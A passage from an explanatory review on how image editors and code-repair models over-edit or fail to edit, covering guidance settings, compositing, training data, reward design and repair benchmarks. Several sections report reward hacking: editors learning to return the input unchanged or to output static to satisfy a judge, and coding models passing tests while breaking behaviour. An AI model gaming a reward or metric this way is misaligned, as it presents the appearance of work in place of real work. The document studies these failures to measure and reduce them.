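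The best evidence of a real shift comes from applying the switch selectively. Troeshestova and colleagues checked attention to the source at step 9 and left an edit alone if that attention was strong or uneven. On GEdit-Bench, this rule switched 68% of edits for FLUX2-Klein 4B. Random selection could switch only 33% at the same average preservation, as scored by the judge, and the rule scored 0.15 points higher on instruction following. On the 9B model, the advantage was 0.09 points. Because preservation was equal, these gains show a better trade-off, though a small one. For the 4B model, the researchers had tuned the rule on the same benchmark.

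Switching adds little computing time. The steps without the source are slightly faster because they have fewer tokens to process. In a test of a ten-step switch, an edit took 5.3 to 6.2 seconds with open models writing the caption, compared with 5.5 seconds for normal editing. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it took 32 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the caption. The caption can also introduce errors. If it describes a gray sofa as green, the editor may produce a convincing green sofa even though the user didn't request that change.

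Blending the two tasks may work better than switching between them. During steps 10 to 19, a mixture with a quarter of the weight on editing got 77.5% on GIE-Bench with an SSIM of 0.766, compared with 76.7% and 0.684 for a full switch over the same steps. However, blending doubled the number of network runs in those steps and lowered the ImgEdit score.

### Settings and prompts in commercial editors

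Users of commercial editors rarely get direct access to guidance scales or attention. OpenAI's closest equivalent was `input_fidelity`, a setting introduced in July 2025 for GPT Image 1. According to OpenAI's *Create image edit* reference, it controls how much effort the model puts into matching the style and features of the input, especially faces. It could be set to low (the default) or high. OpenAI's *Generate images with high input fidelity* (2025) recommended the high setting for faces, logos and small local changes, such as recoloring a mug. That setting used more tokens to represent the input, and the first of several input images kept the finest detail.

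More tokens can carry more information about the source, so the high setting may have improved preservation without weakening instruction following, but OpenAI's guide includes only pictures and no scores to test this. The setting did not confine edits strictly to the masked area. When a developer asked about this at launch, OpenAI replied that masking had not changed.

OpenAI removed this choice with GPT Image 2, which it says always processes inputs at high fidelity. Developers have to omit the setting, and the same applies to GPT-Image-2.6. OpenAI shut down GPT Image 1 in October 2026. Removing the low setting makes sense if OpenAI judged that high fidelity was nearly always better, but users can no longer lower the fidelity when an edit comes out too weak.

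GPT-Image-2.6 has a different control, called complexity, which sets how much the model plans before it draws. It can be low, medium or high. OpenAI warns that higher complexity can introduce unwanted changes and suggests lower settings for focused edits, such as changing a sign, but the default is high.

Most of the remaining control is in the prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends writing "change only X" and then listing what must stay, such as a person's identity, the layout, the lighting and any labels. For precise local edits, it also lists saturation, contrast, camera angle and surrounding objects. Users can also circle the object on a transparent overlay. In the guide's example, a user circles a striped vase and asks for cobalt blue. Both versions of the model recolored the vase and kept its dried stems, but the guide still recommends comparing the rest of the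 picture with the original.

OpenAI publishes no measurements of how well wording such as "change only X" works. Troeshestova and colleagues did not test that wording, but their results with other rewritten instructions suggest that phrasing can help a good deal with some editors. In PICABench, however, describing the expected result in more detail made Bagel's edits more realistic but much less faithful to the source.

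A list of things to preserve can also rule out a change that the edit implies. One of OpenAI's sample prompts is to replace white chairs with wooden ones and preserve the floor shadows. If the new chairs have thinner legs, their shadows should change too. The prompt also specifies photorealistic contact shadows, so the model has to infer which shadows to keep. A more exact request would be to preserve the shadows of everything except the chairs.

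### Compositing the edit into the original

No prompt or setting in these editors guarantees that a pixel will stay the same, hence OpenAI's advice, mentioned earlier, to composite the edit into the original. For each pixel, the final picture is

final = m·edit + (1 − m)·source

where m is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 outside. Wherever m is 0, the edit drops out of the formula, so nothing the model did there can affect the result. The source pixels also never pass through an autoencoder. He and colleagues' method uses a similar formula, but on latents partway through generation, so decoding and the later steps can still alter the background.

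The guarantee holds only if the result is saved in a lossless format such as PNG, because saving it as a JPEG compresses the whole picture again and changes pixels everywhere. The edit also has to line up with the source. GPT-Image-2.6 requires custom output dimensions to be multiples of 16 pixels, so a user can't request an edit of a 1200 by 900 photograph at its original size, because 900 is not a multiple of 16. The user then has to resize or crop the edit before pasting it in. An error in that step can shift or blur the patch, but the pixels outside it stay intact.

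Seams appear because the model also redrew the area around the object. Suppose a plain wall has a brightness of 128 in the source and 133 in the edit. Pasting in the new object with some of the wall around it leaves a step of 5 levels along the edge of the patch, which can show as a faint outline. If m instead falls gradually from 1 to 0 over 20 pixels, the brightness changes by a quarter of a level per pixel, which is too little to notice. The pixels in that strip no longer exactly match the source, so the strip has to lie inside the area that is allowed to change.

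Gradual blending does not help when shapes have moved. If the model shifted a window frame by three pixels, a sharp boundary cuts the frame in two and a soft one shows it double. Aligning the edit with the source before pasting, or putting the boundary where there are no strong lines, fixes this. Neither works well if the model changed the camera angle.

Lighting is harder to repair, since pasting the original back outside the edited region also removes changes that the instruction implies, such as the glow of a lamp that the user asked to switch on. If the model made the whole room warmer in color, the edited region stays warm while the restored room around it is cool. Enlarging the region to include the glow also keeps everything else that the model redrew there.

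The size of the region is therefore also a control. An empty region returns the source unchanged, and a region covering the whole image returns the model's full output. If recoloring a mug has no visible effect on its surroundings, a tight region around the mug removes every side effect outside it without reducing instruction following. For the lamp, there may be no region that includes all of the light but excludes the unwanted changes.

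## How training teaches a model to overreach or to do nothing

Guidance scales, masks and prompts adjust a model after training. Its initial tendency to copy the source depends on its training examples and, in many recent editors, on a reward computed on its own outputs during training. Either can lead the model to edit too much or not at all.

### What the training pairs contain

A training pair shows a picture before and after an edit but doesn't mark which differences the instruction asked for, so the loss trains the model to reproduce all of them. Suppose 1,000 pairs show people before and after glasses are added, and the wallpaper also changes color in 200 of them. A model that learned this data perfectly would change the wallpaper in about 20% of its edits. If the glasses are too faint to see in another 200 of the "after" pictures, the model would also add almost nothing about 20% of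 the time.

Brooks and colleagues had to keep both kinds of bad pair out of InstructPix2Pix's data. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 700 human-written edits and used it to generate the instructions and captions. Both pictures in each of the 100 candidate pairs started from the same noise, and the attention reuse described earlier covered 10% to 90% of the steps. The pictures drift apart with too little reuse, while too much can suppress the edit. The team kept only the pairs that passed three CLIP similarity thresholds.

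| Comparison | Minimum similarity | Pairs it removes |
|---|---|---|
| One picture with the other | 0.75 | Those that differ too much |
| Each picture with its caption | 0.2 | Those that don't show what the captions describe |
| Change in the pictures with change in the captions | 0.2 | Those that show the wrong change |

They ranked the remaining pairs by the third measure and kept at most four out of each 100.

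The first threshold works against over-editing. The third probably removes many invisible edits, because the small difference between the embeddings of two nearly identical pictures points in a roughly random direction and is unlikely to match the captions. Neither is strict. CLIP misses fine detail, so a pair with redrawn wallpaper can pass, and so can a faint edit whose embedding difference happens to match the captions.

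Another way to handle a stray difference is to keep the pair and correct the instruction. In *SuperEdit* (2025), a vision-language model writes a new instruction that better fits the two pictures. If the target has glasses and a darker background, the new instruction can include both, which turns a side effect into a requested change. The method also trains the editor with wrong instructions for the same pair, so that it learns to tell them from the right one. *Instruct-CLIP* (2025) also corrects instructions and, without using masks, reports fewer changes to irrelevant regions than InstructPix2Pix makes.

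Discarding examples can help even when it makes the dataset much smaller. *EditReward* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a scoring model on more than 200,000 human preferences and used it to pick the best 20,000 examples from a noisy public dataset. The editor Step1X-Edit scored 7.1 on GEdit-Bench after training on that selection and 6.7 after training on the full set. The combined score doesn't show whether the selection improved preservation, instruction following or picture quality.

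Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) provide clearer evidence in *HorizonWeaver* that stray differences cause over-editing. They trained an existing editor, UltraEdit, to edit street scenes. Some of their training pairs were photographs taken from nearly the same position on different days. The weather differs within each pair, but so does every car and pedestrian, so the instructions had to include removing all of the traffic and inserting new vehicles one by one. For other pairs, they cut a single object out of a photograph, had another model edit it and blended it back in, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

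They then tested local edits, such as inserting one van, on streets from a different dataset.

| Editor | L1 over the whole picture | DINO similarity in the edited area |
|---|---|---|
| UltraEdit before this training | 0.034 | 0.479 |
| Trained on photographs from different days | 0.185 | 0.307 |
| Trained on both kinds of pair | 0.030 | 0.656 |

Training only on photographs taken on different days increased the error over the whole picture more than fivefold and also made the edited area worse. Adding the other pairs more than reversed both effects. One likely reason is that the backgrounds in the added pairs stayed the same, but those pairs also covered more cities, and Soroco and colleagues made the test pairs by the same procedure.

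### Pairs with no change at all

A more direct way to teach preservation is to use the same picture as source and target. Soroco and colleagues did this with an empty edit mask and an instruction that already matched the scene. The loss is the sum of the L1 and LPIPS distances between the output and the source. The empty mask matters because it marks when the editor should copy. Pairing an unchanged target with a real request, such as adding a van, would teach the editor to ignore requests.

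They also had the editor make a change and then reverse it, with a loss for any difference between the result and the original photograph. An editor that never changes anything would do perfectly on both exercises. Soroco and colleagues point out this danger and add a third loss to counter it:

[1 − cos(E(output), E(after))] + cos(E(output), E(before))

Here E is a CLIP embedding, and "before" and "after" are descriptions of the scene. Returning the source unchanged does badly on both parts, since the picture doesn't match the new description and still matches the old one.

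Together these additions reduced L1 from 0.228 to 0.173 on edits that changed both the weather and the traffic. Soroco and colleagues do not report testing the identical pairs alone, so how much those pairs contributed is unknown.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a target picture, because a judge model scores the editor's own outputs. Many methods generate a group of candidates for the same source and instruction and use each candidate's *advantage*, which compares its reward with the rest of the group:

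advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

An editor can raise its reward in unintended ways, which is called *reward hacking*. Zhao and colleagues trained a text-to-image model only to follow its prompts. When a short prompt just named an object, the model often drew a black shadow of it, which matched the words but was useless as a picture. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that models trained on a wide range of rewards reached high scores with unrealistic pictures full of visual flaws.

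For editing, the judge also needs information about what should stay the same. *Can We Perform Online RL for Image Editing without Editing Rewards?* (2026) describes an attempt to reuse HPSv3, a reward model built for text-to-image generation. HPSv3 judged consistency much less accurately when given the editing instruction than when given a description of the whole target picture. A full description can include details that should stay the same, such as the wallpaper, which an instruction like "add glasses" leaves out.

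### A reward that favored copying

Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 is the clearest case of an editor learning to do nothing. Their judge, FIRM-Edit-8B, rated each candidate for execution (instruction following) and consistency (preservation). They rescaled both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and at first gave them equal weight:

reward = 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency

This was the reward behind the collapse mentioned earlier, in which the editor learned to return its input almost unchanged. Moving some of the weight to execution, for a split of 0.6 and 0.4, reduced the problem but did not solve it. They then tried a product:

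reward = execution × (0.6 + 0.4 × consistency)

An invented example shows how the three rules differ.

| Output | Execution | Consistency | Equal weights | 0.6 and 0.4 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged return | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Faint edit | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Imperfect edit | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Complete redraw | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
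| Perfect edit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, an editor that starts from the imperfect edit gains a little by making the edit fainter and a little more by not making it at all. More generally, if w is the weight on execution, an edit beats an unchanged return only when

w × execution > (1 − w) × (1 − consistency)

The left side is the score an edit gains by following the instruction, and the right side is the score it loses through side effects. Raising w from 0.5 to 0.6 lets more edits pass this test, but an edit with an execution of 0.4 and a consistency of 0.3 still scores only 0.36, less than the 0.40 for returning the input unchanged. Under the product rule, returning the input unchanged always scores 0, so any edit that makes some progress scores higher.

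Zhao and colleagues trained one editor with each rule. Semantic consistency here is GEdit-Bench's minimum of following and preservation.

| Training reward | Semantic consistency | Perceptual quality | GEdit-Bench overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Equal weights | 0.94 | 8.71 | 1.06 | 2.17 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 6.78 | 8.25 | 6.51 | 3.73 |
| Product | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

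The collapse under equal weights is surprising because copying the input was never the best strategy. A perfect edit earns twice as much, and this editor was already good. Zhao and colleagues attribute the collapse to consistency being much easier to raise than execution. An editor can always preserve more by changing less, but following a difficult instruction better takes skill it may not have. Their explanation fits the result, though final benchmark scores can't show each step of the collapse.

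The product rule is also biased. A complete redraw scores 0.6, the same as an edit that is 60% finished and damages nothing, so the rule discourages returning the input unchanged much more than it discourages over-editing. The trained editor shows no sign of having exploited this bias, since its semantic consistency rose slightly. However, most of its overall gain came from perceptual quality, which the reward did not include.

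The choice of judge also mattered. When the general-purpose Qwen3-VL models, which had been too lenient toward small changes, replaced FIRM-Edit-8B, the overall score still rose slightly, to 7.69 with the smaller model and 7.65 with the larger one, but semantic consistency fell to 8.04 and 7.94.

### Rewarding the two failures separately

Chen and colleagues kept instruction following and preservation apart for longer. Their method, ARRO, has Kontext make 16 candidates for each request, and the judge model lists the missed and unintended changes in each. The length of such a list is an unreliable score, because the judge may describe one fault twice in one candidate and combine two faults in another. A language model therefore merges the lists from all 16 candidates into two shared checklists, and the judge goes back to each candidate to mark every item true or false. This gives each candidate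 two rewards:

r₁ = −(number of missed changes)

r₂ = −(number of unintended changes)

Scoring one group takes 33 model calls and about 16 seconds. Two students reviewed 565 checklist items and agreed that the pictures supported 553 of them. Their review did not measure how often the judge assigned a real fault to the wrong candidate.

ARRO then converts each reward into a separate advantage within the group, and adds the two with weights of 0.3 for missed changes and 0.7 for unintended ones. The order of these steps matters. Suppose that for "include a delicious cake", 15 of 16 candidates add the cake, and five of these have one side effect, five have two and five have three. The sixteenth is the unchanged input. The table compares this candidate with the best of the edits.

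| Candidate | Missed | Unintended | Rewards added first | Advantages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged return | 1 | 0 | −0.30 | 0.25 |
| Cake with one side effect | 0 | 1 | −0.70 | 0.74 |

If ARRO added the raw rewards, the unchanged return would rank first, but with separate advantages the version with the cake does. Only one candidate in 16 missed the requested change, so its reward for following the instruction is almost four standard deviations below the group's mean, and a weight of 0.3 is enough to penalize it heavily. The penalty would shrink if unchanged returns became common, because their reward would be closer to the mean.

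Chen and colleagues trained Kontext with several versions of the reward and rated the results with EditScore, an open judge model from *EditScore* (2025) that scores edits from 0 to 10. The scores are averages over four benchmarks.

| Training reward | Average EditScore |
|---|---|
| None | 5.21 |
| Both, as separate advantages | 5.88 |
| Both, added before normalization | 4.35 |
| Missed changes only | 4.09 |
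| Unintended changes only | About 0 |

Training on missed changes alone made Kontext worse than no extra training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to over-editing. That would be expected when training doesn't penalize damage to the input, but an overall score can't confirm it. Merging the checklists was also important, since the average was only 4.96 without it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MT-EditFlow*, also found that adding advantages worked better than adding raw rewards, and the gap grew as training went on. They trained editors on chains of three edits and used different rewards, one from a judge of instruction following and the other from a tool that measures changes in regions the edit should leave alone. A higher weight on preservation improved preservation but held back instruction following. Their best setting was a weight of 0.3 for preservation and 1 for following,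 whereas Chen and colleagues gave preservation the larger weight, 0.7 against 0.3. A good weight for one pair of measures is therefore a poor guide to the right weight for another.

### Why one editor copied and the other made noise

When Kontext was trained only to avoid unintended changes, it was producing fine-grained visual noise by about step 170 rather than copying the input. The count of unintended changes had fallen to zero, but the output followed none of the instructions.

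The two collapses came from different rewards, since half of Zhao and colleagues' reward still depended on carrying out the instruction. But this difference doesn't explain the noise. Copying and noise scored equally well under Chen and colleagues' reward, because an unchanged image has no unintended changes either. Copying also looks easier for Kontext to learn, since it sometimes returns pictures with their content unchanged even without this training.

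Part of the answer may be how the judge decided what counted as a change. In the final check, Chen and colleagues' prompt instructs the judge to mark an item false when in doubt and not to add new items. A judge could reasonably be in doubt about whether the wheels have turned silver in a picture of pure static. The merging step also drops vague entries, which might include a complaint that the whole picture is unrecognizable. Zhao and colleagues' judge instead rated how well the picture preserved the original objects and regions, so static should have received the lowest rating and a copy the highest.

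This is a guess from the published prompts, and neither paper tests it. The experiments also used different editors and training algorithms. Chen and colleagues' algorithm adds randomness when generating candidates, and slightly grainy ones may have scored better if the grain hid small changes from the judge. Whatever started the process, it would have been hard to reverse, because once all 16 candidates are static with a count of zero, they have equal rewards and comparing them no longer shows the model how to improve.

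An easy first test would be to give Chen and colleagues' judge an unchanged copy of the input and a picture of static, and see whether both score zero. Training one editor with only each judge's preservation score would then show whether the judge alone determines the outcome.

### How much preservation improved

Chen and colleagues measured off-target change, meaning the change in pixels outside a mask of the object being edited, on 600 examples. ARRO reduced it by 8.4% compared with unmodified Kontext. That reduction is modest, and a similar one can occur even when the editor gets worse. When they kept the training algorithm but used EditScore's own ratings for instruction following and consistency as rewards, off-target change fell by 6.8%, but the average EditScore dropped to 3.78.

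ARRO's result is more convincing because instruction following also improved, from 6.60 to 7.35 on EditScore's scale. But EditScore's consistency rating barely changed, from 8.36 to 8.31, so the two measures of preservation give different results. The pixel measure uses masks drawn by a segmentation model and has the usual problem with implied changes outside the mask. Chen and colleagues also did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so nobody knows how much of the 8.4% would recur.

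On AnyBench, one of the four benchmarks, ARRO improved overall quality, as measured by EditScore, in 16 of 18 types of edit. The score for moving objects rose most, from 2.51 to 4.09, while the score for removing them fell from 5.85 to 5.62. In a blind comparison on 60 examples, ten people preferred ARRO 61% of the time and the version trained on EditScore's ratings 23% of the time. They judged overall quality rather than preservation, and did not compare ARRO with unmodified Kontext.

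Chen and colleagues also used the same rewards to pick the best tenth of Kontext's outputs, then fine-tuned the model on them. On their own benchmark, this raised consistency from 8.16 to 8.32 but lowered instruction following from 5.99 to 5.79, which looks like a small shift toward editing too little. Reinforcement learning raised instruction following to 7.11 and left consistency almost unchanged at 8.17. The results may differ because fine-tuning only imitates good outputs, while reinforcement learning also steers the model away from bad ones.

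Huang and colleagues improved both scores. On single edits, their training raised Kontext's instruction following from 59.97 to 62.24 and its consistency from 95.32 to 95.75. It had a similar effect on a newer editor, FLUX.2 Klein. The consistency gain is small, and they measured it with the same tool that supplied the training reward.

The most recent attempt, *PreserveReward* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on making the preservation judge more accurate. The judge is given only the full pictures and learns to reproduce the assessments of two versions of itself that had extra information. One was given matching close-ups from the source and the edit, and the other was given both the close-ups and the full pictures. On a test of which of two edits preserves more, PreserveReward's larger judge agreed with people 84.7% of the time, compared with 82.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 53.7%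 for FIRM-Edit-8B. FIRM-Edit-8B's five-point scale may partly explain its low score, because tied scores count as errors whenever people preferred one of the edits.

Li and colleagues then used several judges to train Qwen-Image-2.1 and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate its edits on GEdit-Bench for over-editing, with 10 as the best score.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with people | Over-editing score after training |
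|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.86 |
| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7% | 8.99 |
| PreserveReward-9B | 80.6% | 8.95 |
| RationalRewards-8B | 65.4% | 8.47 |
| EditScore-7B | 59.1% | 8.93 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 53.7% | 8.75 |

The two most accurate judges produced the best editors, but accuracy doesn't explain how the others ranked. RationalRewards-8B agreed with people more often than EditScore-7B did, yet it produced the worst editor in the table. EditScore's good result here also suggests that its failure in Chen and colleagues' experiment came more from the training setup than from the judge.

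The improvement from 8.86 to 8.99 is small, partly because the editor already scored close to the maximum. On KRIS-Bench, which rates consistency from 1 to 5, the larger PreserveReward judge raised the score from 3.67 to 4.07. Li and colleagues do not report instruction-following scores after training. Their sample pictures show completed edits, and the over-editing prompt specifies an "effective" edit, which may lower the score of an image returned unchanged. But they trained the editor on preservation scores, which can favor smaller edits, so the higher ratings could be partly due to the editor attempting less.

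## Code and prose: when the smallest correct edit is known

Computer programs allow a cleaner test than pictures, because nobody knows exactly what the ideal edit to a picture looks like. Researchers can plant a bug in a working program and ask a model to fix it, already knowing that undoing the bug is a tiny repair that works. The program's tests also catch a model that does nothing, because the buggy version fails them.

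### Planting a bug and measuring the repair

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, built such a benchmark from 400 problems in BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. A program altered each solution in one or two places, using 14 kinds of change, such as swapping a plus for a minus, ending a loop one step early or reversing a condition. The researchers kept an altered solution only if it failed the original tests. The functions average about ten lines. Half can be repaired by changing a single token, such as an operator or a number, and none needs changes to more than two lines.

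To measure a repair, they remove comments and formatting, split the code into tokens, and count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one version into the other. Dividing by the number of tokens in the longer version gives a distance d between 0 and 1. If C is the corrupted function, G the original and M the model's output, then

excess distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

A score of 0 means that the model changed as much as the known repair does, and a positive score means that it changed more. Take an invented function that should add up a list of prices but contains `-=` where it should have `+=`:

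```
total = 0
for x in prices:
    total -= x
return total
```

This body has 13 tokens, and the repair replaces one of them.

| Output | Token edits | Tokens in longer version | Distance | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected sign | 1 | 13 | 0.077 | 0 |
| Corrected sign, plus a check that returns 0 for an empty list | 7 | 19 | 0.368 | 0.291 |
| Whole body replaced with `return sum(prices)` | 12 | 13 | 0.923 | 0.846 |
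| Unchanged return | 0 | 13 | 0 | −0.077 |

The added check is unnecessary because the loop already gives 0 for an empty list. The third version has by far the highest excess, although many programmers would find it the clearest of the four. Returning the input unchanged gives the lowest excess, so ranking editors by this number alone would again put one that does nothing first.

Zhu and colleagues avoid that by averaging only over repairs that pass the tests. But each model's average then covers a different set of problems, so a weak model that fixes only the easiest bugs can have a low average excess distance. The excess distance should therefore be reported with the pass rate.

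Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models wrote them. Among pairs with a majority preference, they found the repair with the lower excess distance easier to review in 94.8% of cases and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. In a separate check of 100 working repairs with high excess distance, one reviewer found unnecessary edits in 79 and a valid alternative fix in 17, and could not decide on the other 4. The measure is a good guide to over-editing on average, but it sometimes penalizes a valid fix such as `return sum(prices)`.

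### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

One of the planted bugs was an off-by-one error that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 that checked the input, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The short and long repairs pass the same five tests. Among the models that fixed this bug in all five attempts, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

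Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5. It labeled 64% as adding broad checks or fallbacks, 63% as solving the task afresh instead of patching the existing code and, more worryingly, 35% as changing the function's outputs or other effects. In one case, GPT-5.5 itself turned a file with one record per line into a single long list. The tests still passed, but any other program that read the file line by line would have broken.

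The basic prompt ended with "Fix and complete my function." A second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, this clause cut the average excess distance from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the average pass rate from 81.5% to 83.7%. The excess fell in all 50 cases, and the pass rate rose in 40. The word "complete" may invite additions, so a plainer request might produce less over-editing. Both prompts contain the word, however, so it doesn't bias the comparison.

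| Model | Pass rate | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 72.3% to 81.0% | 0.395 to 0.226 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 82.3% to 83.3% | 0.299 to 0.159 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no reasoning | 91.8% to 93.2% | 0.070 to 0.056 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.0% to 78.2% | 0.232 to 0.171 |

Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, had mixed effects. With the basic prompt, it slightly reduced unnecessary edits for most of the models compared, but not for Claude Opus 4.7. With the added clause, it made Grok 4.3 more faithful to the original and DeepSeek V3.2 less so. Increasing model size didn't reliably reduce unnecessary edits either. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, larger models generally fixed more bugs, but the excess distance of their working repairs rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion.

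Other benchmarks also show that passing tests and editing precisely are separate skills. An early measure in *Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) counted the changed lines that the tests never run, so it missed needless rewriting of lines the tests do run. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) plants bugs, asks for minimal edits in its main tests, and measures precision, roughly the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. On bugs spanning several lines, GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 84.3% of programs with a precision of 60.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 75.8% with a precision of 77.8%. In a separate test with older models, letting them retry after a failure raised the pass rate, but precision stayed about the same or fell.

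### Why both scores can rise together

The extra clause improved both preservation and correctness. This is compatible with the trade-off in image editing, because the relationship between the two can change direction as edits grow. A model that changes nothing fixes no bugs. The pass rate rises as its edits grow to the size of the repair, and beyond that point every extra line could break something. A model that over-edits by default is past that point, so asking it to change less can improve both scores. Asking it to change still less would eventually stop it from making the repair.

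This benchmark makes that easy to see because every bug in it has a tiny repair. The pass rate also partly measures preservation, since breaking working code can make a test fail. By contrast, when a model edits a portrait to add glasses, redrawing the wallpaper doesn't affect its score for adding them.

Results from stronger prompts hint that restricting edits too much may lower the pass rate. When Zhu and colleagues limited the model Qwen3-14B to three changed lines, its excess distance fell to 0.024 and its pass rate was 79.3%. When they told it to locate the bug before fixing it, its excess distance was 0.050 and its pass rate was 81.3%. The difference in pass rate is eight problems out of 400, which could be chance.

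*QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Asking for minimal changes cut GPT-4's pass rate from 69.5% to 56.0% but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 56.7% to 68.0%. Both models are old, but the results show that one sentence in a prompt can help one model and harm another on the same task.

### Training models to make small repairs

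Zhu and colleagues also trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 4,141 programs with planted bugs. They tested it on the kinds of bug in its training data and on 20 new kinds.

| Training method | Pass rate, familiar kinds | Pass rate, new kinds | Excess distance, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on the known repairs | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 |
| Supervised, on the model's own smallest working repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 |
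| Preference training, smallest working repair over largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 |

The model trained on the known repairs overfitted. It became very good at undoing familiar bugs but fixed fewer than half of the new kinds, and its tiny excess distance covers only its successful repairs. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a general coding test, also fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 33.2% on that test and fixed about as many new kinds of bug as the two remaining methods, with much smaller edits.

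The reward was 0.1 minus the excess distance for a working repair and −0.2 for a failed one. Returning the input unchanged therefore earns −0.2, which rules out the shortcut that Zhao and colleagues' image editor learned. But a good repair can earn less than a failed one. In the price example, the version with the pointless check earns −0.19, barely more than a failed repair, and `return sum(prices)` earns −0.75. This matters little when every bug has a one-token repair, but it could discourage useful simplification elsewhere.

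The effect of the training carried over in part to Defects4J, a set of real bugs in Java programs. Training a 14-billion-parameter version in the same way reduced its excess distance from 0.105 to 0.074, while its pass rate went from 14.9% to 14.5%. So few repairs worked that this is only modest evidence about real maintenance.

Rewarding correctness alone can make over-editing worse. Ke and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way on Verilog repair, and its pass rate rose from 57.4% to 68.4%, but the share of its outputs that were both correct and no larger than the reference repair fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. They then added a penalty for large edits, which applies only to correct repairs and only once enough of the model's attempts at a problem succeed. With the penalty, the pass rate was 68.7%, and the share of outputs that were both correct and no larger than the reference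 was 68.1%. *PAFT* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes models to preserve the tokens that a repair leaves unchanged. This raised the pass rate in all six comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning and reduced edit distance by up to 32.6%.

A badly balanced reward can still teach a code model to make no edits. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) found in *CROCODIL* that models tend to change more when they edit code written by another model. The four open models they studied did so in 14 of 16 pairings. To correct this, the researchers trained one of the four, Olmo3 7B, with a reward that multiplies a test score by a similarity score. The test score gives 0.2 if the code builds, up to 0.4 for passing tests the function already passed, and up to 0.4 for passing tests of the new behavior.

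An unchanged function that still builds therefore scores about 0.6. A perfect edit scores 0.75 if it is as large as the developer's, but only 0.6 if it is twice as large by the size measure used. After training, the model's edits were about half as large, and it passed more tests on code written by other models. But it returned about 20% of functions unchanged and sometimes skipped a renaming that the task required. Multiplying the scores didn't remove the incentive to copy, because the test score rewards old behavior as well as new.

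### When a larger patch is worth having

Extra code can be useful. If a function receives data from untrusted sources, a check for bad input may prevent a crash that no test covers, and a clearer structure can make the next change easier. But sixty new lines give someone who asked only for a bug fix more code to review. Zhu and colleagues limit their conclusions to small local repairs. They exclude new features, redesigns and open-ended programming, where a broad rewrite may be the goal.

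In real projects, the right size of a patch is less clear. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) compared 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. The median system's successful patches contained 2.2 times as many changes as the developers' own patches. Asking for minimal patches made little difference, unlike in the tests on single functions.

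In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) looked at what the additional changes were. They tested 18 models, including several released since the single-function tests, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. For 7,660 successful patches, they undid each block of changed lines separately, reran the tests, and counted the block as needed if a test failed.

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, much as Luo and colleagues had found. But 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. In code alone, the median model changed slightly fewer lines than the developer. On average, 88.7% of the code blocks in a model's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% for developers. This share varied widely among models, from 90.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 76.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

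Whether models or developers score higher depends on the check. Tests overlook some behavior, so Goel and colleagues added a check that also counts a block as needed if undoing it moves the program's behavior away from the developer's version. Developers then scored 97.0% and models 92.5%. This check favors developers, because undoing any block of theirs that affects behavior necessarily moves the program away from their own version. When every block that affected behavior counted as needed, models were again slightly ahead, at 97.8% to 97.0%. These results don't support a general claim that current agents write more unnecessary code than people do, but the unneeded code still deserves review, since undoing it changed the program's behavior in 89% of the cases probed.

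On longer tasks, stronger models seem to write a larger share of unnecessary code. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 large programming tasks in five languages, 58% of the extra edits were code, and the share of tasks a model solved had a correlation of −0.59 with the share of its code that was needed. On SWE-bench Verified, the two shares were almost unrelated.

The added tests were often useful. When Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, while the existing tests in the same files caught 46%. Many projects expect a new test with every fix, so in those projects the test is an implied change even if the bug report doesn't mention one.

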